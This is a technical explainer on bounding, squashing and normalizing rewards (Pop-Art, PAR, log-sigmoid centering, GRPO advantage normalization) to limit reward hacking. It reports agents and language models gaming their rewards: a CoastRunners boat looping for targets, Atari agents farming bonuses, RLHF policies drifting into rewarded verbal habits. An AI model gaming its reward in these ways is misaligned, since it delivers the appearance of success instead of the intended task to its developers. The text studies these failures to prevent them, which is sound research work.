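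Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the running statistics match the seven honest scores, with a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If the exploit then scores 20, its normalized target under the old statistics would be 13.8. Pop-Art first updates the mean to 4.6 and the standard deviation to 5.3, which lowers the target to 2.9 and protects the network from a very large update. But the gap between the best and worst honest responses also shrinks, from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.8. The exploit is still worth 20 points, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value will pick it.

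Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on 57 games with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values. With raw rewards, the typical gradient norms of 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this range to almost four, and Pop-Art, without clipping, reduced it to less than two.

The scores changed much less on average. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34% in human-normalized score. Despite the small median, scores on some games changed a lot in both directions. The agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, and its scores rose sharply in Gopher and Centipede but fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

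Learning from raw rewards instead of clipped ones lowered scores in some games. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they considered only rewards within about a dozen seconds. Over that horizon, the number of rewards happened to be a better guide to the final score than the total points. Clipping can therefore improve true performance by accident, so a higher score under clipping is not evidence that it removed an exploit.

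### The square-root squashing function

Pohlen and colleagues compressed the values instead of normalizing them. They used the function

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01,$$

which grows roughly like a square root, so 100 becomes about 10. The network learns squashed action values, and its target is

$$h\!\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\big(Q(s', a')\big)\right).$$

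The algorithm converts the next situation's value back into points, adds the reward in points, and squashes the sum with $h$. Squashing each reward separately would change the objective, much as clipping does, because many small rewards would again outweigh one large one. Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the learned values converge to $h(Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ are the correct values. Since $h$ is an increasing function, the same action has the highest value under both.

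In the eight-response example, the exploit's value falls from 20 to 3.8 and the best honest response's falls from 5 to 1.5, so the exploit still ranks first. Its lead over the best honest response shrinks from 3.75 to 2.1 times the gap between the best and worst honest responses.

When rewards are random, however, the network averages squashed values, which favors more certain rewards. An action that yields 100 points one time in ten is worth 10 points on average, but its average squashed value is only 1.0. An action that always yields 8 points has a squashed value of 2.1, so the agent prefers it. Squashing therefore works against actions whose large rewards are rare, whether they are exploits or legitimate risks, but not against an exploit that yields a large reward every time.

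The theory for random environments is also weak. Pohlen and colleagues guarantee convergence only if $\gamma$ is below a limit of about 0.02 for their function, and they trained with 0.999. Their agent, which also learned from human demonstrations, still beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. In a test on six games, removing the squashing function or replacing it with Pop-Art made the agent significantly worse. They suggest that Pop-Art did worse because the demonstrations put very high rewards into the first batches, before its statistics had adapted, so the comparison may be weak evidence about Pop-Art without demonstrations.

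Later Atari agents mostly followed Pohlen and colleagues in using squashing. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) describes it as the dominant way to learn from unclipped rewards, used in several large agents up to Agent57, the strongest at the time. Researchers have kept looking for simpler options. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021), for example, presents a scaling rule that needs no tuning, clipping or adaptation. The 2023 work on reward scales still describes clipping as typical for Atari.

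Dann and Thangarajah also built a game, Ponglantis, on which Pop-Art fails. It begins as Pong, and once the player has scored 10 points it switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress past the Pong phase, probably because the first rewards from Atlantis enlarged the scale so much that the learning signal from Pong almost vanished. The agent still had to score in Pong to reach Atlantis. DQN with squashing made some progress. In a variant of Pong where each point scored doubles the later rewards, both methods essentially failed. An exploit with an enormous reward would presumably weaken the learning signal from legitimate play in the same way.

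### Jackpots and loops

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward capping among ten preliminary ideas for preventing reward hacking. It suggests that in some cases "simply capping the maximum possible reward may be an effective solution", because capping can prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies". The same section gives the example of an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward.

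The other two sentences are caveats. The first is that capping cannot stop a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt from closing its eyes. That robot gets the same reward as one that has cleaned the room, so no cap can separate them. The same problem arises with a pass-or-fail verifier. The second caveat is that a designer might need to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step.

The racing boat from the first section shows why. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets as they reappeared, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It scored 20% higher on average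 than human players.

No single reward in this exploit is unusual, because each target gives the same reward it would give during normal racing. The gain comes from hitting targets repeatedly, much as rubric-trained models gained by adding material that earned small amounts of credit. A limit on the reward per step doesn't affect the exploit unless it is low enough to shrink ordinary rewards too. Even the total is only 20% above the human average, so it would hardly count as an outlier.

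Toromanoff and colleagues found that an Atari agent trained with clipped rewards learned to collect the same reappearing bonus in Bank Heist over and over until time ran out. They saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Kangaroo, the agent never tried to leave the first level. The researchers suspect that clipping made this worse, because a larger reward for reaching the next level would have counted the same as any other.

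### Capping each step or capping the total

An imaginary race illustrates the difference between the two caps. An honest racer hits 50 targets worth 1 point each and gets a bonus of 100 for finishing. A looping boat hits 180 targets and never finishes, so it scores 20% more than the honest racer, as in CoastRunners. A third strategy triggers a bug that gives 1,000 points once.

| Strategy | No cap | Each step capped at 1 | Total capped at 150 |
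|---|---|---|---|
| Honest race | 150 | 51 | 150 |
| Loop | 180 | 180 | 150 |
| Jackpot | 1,000 | 1 | 150 |

The cap on each step nearly eliminates the jackpot. But it also removes most of the bonus for finishing, so the loop now earns 3.5 times as much as the honest race, up from 1.2 times. The cap works on the jackpot only because the bug gives its reward once. If the agent could trigger the bug at every step, the jackpot would become another loop that earns the maximum reward each time.

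Capping the total reward makes all three strategies equal, which removes the gain from exploiting the game but gives the agent no reason to race. With discounting, the jackpot is still worth more than the other two because its whole reward arrives immediately, while at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value. To set the cap, the designer must also know how much an honest run scores. A cap of 200 would still let the loop outscore an honest run, and a cap of 120 would cut the bonus for finishing from 100 to 70.

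The two caps are the same for a language model that gets one reward per response, but they differ when a model takes many rewarded steps in one task, as an agent might.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward with a bounded total in a small grid world, where an agent trained with PPO had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On top of the reward for the goal, the agent got a reward for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the drive $D$ is the sum of their squares, 0.75 at the start. Every step pays the drop in drive, so the undiscounted total for an episode of $T$ steps is

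$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

Dropping and picking up the key again cannot beat this limit, because the needs must grow back first, and their growth subtracts as much reward as the next relief adds. Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for every event, which limits the reward per step but not the total. In all 20 training runs, the agent farmed this bonus, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. PPO also never learned the task from the goal reward alone in that configuration, so the goal reward offered little competition to farming.

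The bounded reward worked poorly once the agent could tamper with it. When Metoyer added an action that reset all needs to zero, PPO solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. With the cap, reaching the goal could still earn more than missing it. An episode that missed the goal could earn at most 0.75, while some route to the goal earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. PPO failed to find those routes, and its policies stayed close to random. In one configuration, PPO solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with the tamperable reward and 11 of 20 with no extra reward.

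Penalizing the exploit directly worked better than the cap. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. But a designer has to identify an exploit before penalizing it, and can apply a cap without doing so.

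## Caps and bounded transforms on learned reward models

A reward model's score has no upper limit, so a designer might cap it, as DQN capped Atari scores. The score also has no natural zero, which makes it hard to decide which scores are suspiciously high. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounding and reshaping the reward among the ways to keep strong optimization from turning small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

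In the five transforms below, $r$ is the raw score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $z = 0$.

| Transform | Reward used in training | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | $\min(r,\ c)$ | The designer's constant $c$ |
| Clipping | $\mathrm{clip}(r,\ \mu - s,\ \mu + s)$ | Running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the rewards |
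| Min-max scaling | $\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$ | Running minimum and maximum of the rewards |
| Log-sigmoid centering | $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | Score of a good reference response |
| Preference As Reward (PAR) | $\dfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m})$ | Scores of $M$ ordinary reference responses |

PAR rewards a response with the predicted probability that a person would prefer it to a reference response, which usually comes from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models follow, this probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the two responses' scores.

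With a ceiling of 6, the exploit in the eight-response example scores 6 and the best honest response still scores 5. Their GRPO advantages are 1.76 and 1.12, compared with 2.6 and 0 for the raw scores. PAR with a single reference score of 3 gives the exploit 1.00 and the best honest response 0.88, which makes their advantages 1.59 and 1.18. With either transform, the update reinforces the best honest response, but the exploit still has the highest advantage.

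### Why a cap needs a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. A strictly increasing transform doesn't change which response scores highest, so the exploit remains optimal however small its margin becomes. A hard ceiling can at best make the exploit tie with the best honest response. With a ceiling of 5, for example, both would score 5 and either would be optimal.

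The size of the lead starts to matter when training also charges for KL divergence. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

over all policies whose probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

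$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the exploit's probability by that of an honest response cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{honest})} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}}}{\beta}\right).$$

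Training multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest response by an exponential of the reward gap. Suppose the reference model produces the exploit once for every 1,000 honest responses, and $\beta = 1$. A gap of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the exploit ends up 22 times as likely as the honest response. If a cap reduces the gap to 2, the odds are multiplied by only 7.4, and the trained model produces the exploit about 7 times for every 1,000 honest responses.

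Raising $\beta$ instead of capping the reward would suppress useful learning too. A cap is more selective if it shrinks the exploit's lead more than the differences between honest responses. Transforms can be compared by setting $\beta$ for each so that the exploit becomes exactly twice as likely as the best honest response, starting from equal probabilities, and then measuring how much the policy still learns about honest responses.

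| Reward | Exploit's lead over the best honest response | Gap between the best and worst honest responses | $\beta$ | Best honest response compared with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 15 | 4 | 21.6 | 1.2 times as likely |
| Min-max scaling | 0.79 | 0.21 | 1.14 | 1.2 times as likely |
| Ceiling at 6 | 1 | 4 | 1.44 | 16 times as likely |
| PAR, reference 3 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 84 times as likely |

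The ceiling and PAR allow far more useful learning at the same level of protection. Min-max scaling changes nothing, because it divides every gap by 19 and a smaller $\beta$ cancels the division. The ceiling works well partly because it sits just above the honest scores. A ceiling of 15 would leave the best honest response only 1.3 times as likely as the worst.

A bounded reward can still change the odds by a very large factor if $\beta$ is small. PAR's rewards can differ by at most 1, but at $\beta = 0.01$ a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with rewards of 0 and 1, any advantage in expected reward eventually outweighs closeness to the base model as $\beta$ shrinks, and the policy can collapse onto a few accepted outputs.

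### Log-sigmoid centering

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the formula for the KL-regularized optimum to derive a transform. They begin with the policy they want, which is the reference model restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p(\text{good} \mid y)$. With an exponent $1/\beta$ on the second factor to adjust its strength, the target is

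$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p(\text{good} \mid y)^{1/\beta}.$$

This matches the optimum $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$ if the training reward is $u(y) = \log p(\text{good} \mid y)$. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a person would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and taking its log gives log-sigmoid centering.

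The transformed reward rises almost point for point with the raw score well below the reference and flattens toward 0 above it, so improving a poor response raises the reward much more than improving a good one. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds in favor of the second response by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

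The reference has to vary by prompt because the same score can mean different things on different prompts. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO against reward models of 220 million parameters, repeating the training at several KL penalty strengths. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a prompted PaLM 2 model. Under both evaluations, training on the transformed reward gave better results at every KL distance from the starting model. This is good evidence that the transform did more than slow learning. The larger reward model may share flaws with the small ones, but the prompted model was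 not trained on those preference labels.

As expected, the transformed reward produced fewer very high and very low scores at similar KL divergence. It also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting a reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than using the raw reward. A reference that is too low flattens the reward before the policy has learned much, and one that is too high leaves the reward almost linear.

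The transform also helps when training adds up several rewards. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have equal sums, because a very high score on one property makes up for a poor score on the other. The sum of transformed scores favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. Since each transformed score is at most 0, exploiting one reward model cannot make up for a failure on the other. In experiments with both rewards, the weighted sum of raw scores lost quality at high KL divergence, where the transformed sum did far better.

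### Preference As Reward and its competitors

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) compared these transforms directly and introduced PAR in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They propose that the training reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. PAR fits both principles because its sigmoid is bounded and is steepest when responses score about the same as the reference responses, as a new policy's do.

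The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) on roughly 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, starting from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model trained to imitate preferred responses. The reward model matched about 70% of held-out preferences, and PPO ran for one pass through the prompts (an epoch) with a KL coefficient of only 0.005. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, judged each policy against the SFT model.

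The comparison included three methods that change the reward model itself. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates a quality score from a length score, and Reg penalizes large scores during reward-model training. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. For the last column, Fu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest win rate on their own test prompts.

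| Method | Win rate after one epoch | Win rate of the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Log-sigmoid centering | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg | 0.0% | 69.4% |

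After a full epoch, PPO on the raw reward had ruined the model. When asked to outline a presentation on chips in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads". Clipping did no better, while min-max scaling and PAR kept nearly all of their gains. In the paper's abstract, PAR leads its competitors by at least 5 percentage points, but on this benchmark it leads min-max scaling by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction.

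At their best checkpoints, however, all methods reached between 69% and 72%, including PPO on the raw reward. PAR did slightly worse at its best checkpoint than at its last one, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance. Its benefit in this experiment was to keep a good policy from deteriorating, and someone who could measure true quality during training would have gained about as much by stopping early.

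The training curves suggest a threshold at a proxy reward of about 6, where PPO on the raw reward, clipping, normalization by the running mean and standard deviation, and log-sigmoid centering all began to lose quality. Min-max scaling and PAR stayed below that level. Lowering a hard ceiling on the reward reduced hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The run with the higher coefficient reached about the same proxy reward as PAR but had a consistently lower win rate. This is the study's best evidence that PAR does more than slow learning, although equal proxy reward does not guarantee equal KL divergence.

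Min-max scaling, WARM and PAR all held up through the first epoch. In the second, min-max scaling and WARM deteriorated, while PAR kept a high win rate. With the larger Llama3-8B and a different dialogue dataset, PAR held a win rate above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 but showed signs of hacking toward the end.

Other tests support PAR's choice of reference and sigmoid shape. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten, but a sigmoid with no reference did much worse. With a steeper sigmoid whose midpoint lay 3 points above the reference, the policy learned more slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

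The theory behind PAR is weaker than the experiments. Fu and colleagues claim that among increasing functions from 0 to 1 with the value one half at zero, the sigmoid minimizes the variance of the policy gradient. Their proof arrives at the equation

$$f''(z) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, p(z)\, f(z),$$

where $p$ is the normal density and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The right side is always positive, so a solution would have to curve upward everywhere, but the sigmoid curves downward above zero and cannot be a solution. They also prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite at the discount factor of 1 they trained with. Their simpler observation still stands that PPO's value function had a steadier loss under PAR, presumably because it never had to predict very large rewards.

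### Why clipping failed

Clipping limits the reward as strictly as PAR does, but the policy trained with it ended with a win rate of zero. Fu et al. do not explain why, but the most likely reason is that the clipping limit changes as the policy changes.

If the running statistics reflect only the seven honest responses in the example, the clipping window's upper limit is 4.1, and the exploit scores no more than the best honest response. Once the statistics include the exploit, the limit is 10.8. A running average would raise the limit more gradually. As the policy's average score rises, the window rises with it, so beating the current average always earns about as much as it did at the start. Clipping then limits how much one response can gain in one update, but not how far the average score can rise over training.

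PAR's reference responses come from the original model, so the raw scores at which its reward levels off stay fixed during training. One more point of raw score adds about 0.25 to the PAR reward near the reference, 0.045 at three points above it, and 0.007 at five. The KL penalty doesn't shrink in the same way, so its relative weight grows. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, PAR acts locally like the raw reward with a coefficient of 0.02 near the reference, 0.11 at three points above it, and 0.75 at five.

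Min-max scaling also has a moving limit, but it probably worked because it strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward. If raw scores span 20 points, dividing them by 20 has the same effect on the optimum as raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1, which also reduced hacking in the run on raw rewards. The standard deviation is usually several times smaller than the range, so dividing by it strengthens the penalty much less. This would explain why normalizing by the standard deviation failed while min-max scaling worked for one epoch. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the KL coefficient during training to keep the divergence near a target. Min-max scaling should then give almost no protection, because the adjustment would cancel its effect on the penalty.

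The reference in log-sigmoid centering is fixed but higher, so its reward flattens later. The KL coefficient in this comparison was also a quarter of the smallest that Wang and colleagues used with the same transform. The two sets of reward models may differ in scale, so the coefficients are only roughly comparable, but a weak KL penalty could account for much of the difference between the studies.

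With the same small coefficient, PAR itself should fail on prompts where only an exploit can reach the flat part of the curve. In the eight-response example, the exploit leads the best honest response by only 0.12 under PAR, but at a coefficient of 0.005 this lead multiplies its odds by more than 20 billion. If honest responses could score five points above the reference, the exploit's lead would be under 0.007 and multiply its odds by at most 3.8. PAR therefore works best on prompts where honest responses can also reach the flat part of the curve.

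### Constrained RLHF

Before PAR, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed a method in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that tries to raise the average proxy reward to the threshold beyond which further increases lower true performance, and hold it there. They call this threshold the proxy point.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for true performance. In the most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while each average reward $v_i$ equals its proxy point $\theta_i$:

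$$\max_\pi \ -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) = \theta_i \ \text{ for each reward } i.$$

The algorithm learns a weight for each reward as it trains. The weight rises while the reward's average is below the target and falls while the average is above it. The weight can become negative, and the update then pushes the reward back down. A ceiling only removes the incentive to push the reward higher.

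This version and one that treated the proxy points as minimum levels both outperformed PPO with fixed weights. The version with exact targets was also more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long. The targets had to be accurate, since setting them 10% lower sped up early progress but led to a lower plateau, and setting them 10% higher let the policy overoptimize. The best pair of targets differed from the proxy points of the two rewards taken separately, because the rewards were correlated.

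Finding these targets requires measuring true performance. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary training runs, and later a search that adjusted the targets within a single run, but both methods needed the evaluation metric during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used constrained PPO as a baseline for a learned reward model. It located the proxy point by comparing repeated training runs with a gold model and kept the most cautious value. A designer with that much access to a gold reward could also just stop training when it falls.

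A policy can also meet a target for average reward through a few outliers. The eight responses in the example average 5, so a policy that exploits the reward one time in eight meets a target of 5, even though the other seven responses average 2.9. If the reward error is heavy-tailed, a policy can meet the target through extremely rare exploits, with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. A limit on each response's reward would prevent this.

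### Transforms under group normalization

GRPO already normalizes rewards within each group, which makes some of these transforms redundant. If a transform changes every reward to $ar + b$ with $a > 0$, the group's mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation $as$, so the advantage is

$$\frac{(ar + b) - (a\mu + b)}{as} = \frac{r - \mu}{s},$$

exactly as before. Min-max scaling therefore has no effect on these advantages when all responses in a group share the same minimum and maximum. No increasing transform has any effect when a verifier returns only two values, because any function of two values is linear on them. A curved transform such as PAR can change the advantages when scores take many values. Online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the better and worse of two responses, uses only their order and so ignores every strictly increasing transform.

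Fu and colleagues also trained Gemma2-2B with GRPO, using groups of five, and saw no reward hacking. The win rate fell late in training, but so did the proxy reward. Before this collapse, PAR was slightly better than plain GRPO. They attribute the lack of hacking to GRPO's normalization, but a result from one setup can't show that normalization protects against hacking in general.

A larger experiment casts doubt on it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on groups of 16 responses, using a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while an outside benchmark declined. The clinical counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the creative writing benchmark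 fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Dividing by the standard deviation might have changed the result, but not which responses in a group gained or lost probability.

Most of the exploits were habits. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A cap might do little about these habits, as with padding under rubric-based rewards.

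Baldo and colleagues identified these habits explicitly and penalized them. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 responses, looked for undesirable behavior that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote a description of it. A smaller model then checked every response against the current list of descriptions, and each match lowered the reward by 0.5 points. The final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5. The peak scores also rose, from 3.69 to 3.92 and from 58.9 to 62.1, whereas PAR did not raise the peak in its own tests.

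Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) object to reward transforms in *GEOALIGN* because these adjust only how much a response contributes to the update, and two responses with equally high rewards can push the policy in very different directions. Their method takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and computes the difference between the policy's internal representations of the better and worse response. It flags responses whose differences point away from the batch's general direction and replaces them with others from the same prompt. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method outperformed PAR in dialogue and in mathematics with a binary verifier. But a rare, legitimate success could also point in an unusual direction, so the method can penalize it much as a cap does.

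## Normalizing and clipping advantages

A reward cap acts before the algorithm computes advantages. After that computation, most implementations of PPO and GRPO divide the advantages by their standard deviation, and some also clip the result. Developers do this to keep training stable, but it also limits how strongly an update can reinforce an exploit.

### Batch normalization and group normalization

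PPO implementations commonly normalize over a batch:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of all advantages in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and very small ones make them vanish. It warns that small batches give noisy statistics. GRPO uses nearly the same formula, but takes the mean and standard deviation from the responses to a single prompt.

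Normalization shrinks an exploit's advantage much more in a small pool than in a large one. Suppose a PPO batch contains the exploit from the running example and 511 honest responses with the same spread of scores as the original seven. If the value function predicts 2.9, batch normalization reduces the exploit's advantage from 17.1 to 11.7 and the best honest response's from 2.1 to 1.4, so the exploit's is still about eight times as large. In a GRPO group of eight, normalization reduces the exploit's advantage from 15 to 2.59, and the best honest response's stays at 0.

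### The square-root bound

The 2.59 is close to a hard limit. Normalized advantages in a group of $G$ responses sum to 0, and their squares sum to $G$. If one response has advantage $A_j$, the other $G-1$ advantages must sum to $-A_j$. Their squares add up to the least when they share this sum equally, which gives at least $A_j^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

$$A_j^2 + \frac{A_j^2}{G-1} \le G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |A_j| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

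The limit is 2.65 for a group of 8, 3.87 for a group of 16, and 22.6 for a batch of 512. It is slightly lower, $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, in code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$. A response reaches the limit only if all the others get the same reward, as when one response passes a pass-or-fail verifier and the rest fail.

Within one prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation only acts like a smaller step size, so it protects against an exploit by reducing that prompt's weight relative to other prompts. *TRiMS* (2026) points out that with binary rewards the squared advantages add up to the group size $G$ in every group, and the same holds for any rewards that are not all equal. Before normalization, the squares in the exploit's group add up to 268, compared with about 12 in a group of eight honest responses with a similar spread. Afterwards, both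 add up to 8, so an exploit on one prompt cannot outweigh the rest of the batch.

### How an outlier erases honest differences

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, describe the cost of this protection. Their Proposition 2.1 adds an amount $\Delta$ to one reward $r_j$ and keeps the others fixed. The group's mean rises by $\Delta/G$, and its variance becomes

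$$s_\Delta^2 = s^2 + \frac{\Delta}{G}\left[2(r_j - \bar{r}) + \Delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\right],$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s^2$ are the original mean and variance. For large $\Delta$, the variance grows with $\Delta^2$, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to $\Delta$. The outlier's advantage then approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, while every other advantage approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. The difference between any two of the other responses is

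$$A_i - A_k = \frac{r_i - r_k}{s_\Delta},$$

which shrinks to 0. The table shows what happens in the running example as the exploit's score changes.

| Exploit's score | Exploit's advantage | Best honest response | Worst honest response | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.76 | +1.12 | −1.44 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 2.37 | +0.47 | −1.04 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 2.59 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.64 | −0.31 | −0.44 | 0.12 |
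| 1,000 | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.01 |

Because normalization caps the exploit's advantage, raising its score from 20 to 1,000 increases that advantage by only 2%. But it also removes 98% of the remaining gap between the advantages of the best and worst honest responses. The update then makes the exploit more likely and reduces the likelihood of all honest responses about equally, so the policy learns almost nothing about the task from that prompt.

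Li and colleagues measured this loss on saved reward-model scores for 5,000 groups of 16 responses. They shifted one score in each group and compared the differences among the other 15 before and after. A shift of 4 standard deviations left 14.5% of the original contrast, and 16 left 3.6%. The test is severe because they used the standard deviation over all prompts, which was about seven times the typical spread within a group. In the running example, about a fifth of the contrast remains. They trained no policy for this test, so it measures damage to the update and not reward hacking. Their own method replaces the group mean with a robust estimator and bounds each response's distance from it.

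### Small exploits with full-size advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences in reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the quality gap in the first is ten times as large.

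This is a problem when exploits are small. With the rubric-based rewards of Mahmoud and colleagues, wrongly crediting one average criterion adds about 0.04 to the reward. If seven answers score 0.60 and a padded one scores 0.64, the padded answer gets an advantage of 2.65, slightly more than the 20-point exploit gets in the running example.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, showed that this effect can ruin a training run. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and added a reward for correctly predicting the next observation. At each step, the model got 0.1 times the change in its prediction score, so this added reward could total at most 0.1 per episode. Every ALFWorld run that kept it with ordinary GRPO normalization still collapsed. The models drifted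 toward familiar, predictable situations until their predictions were almost always right and they almost never completed a task.

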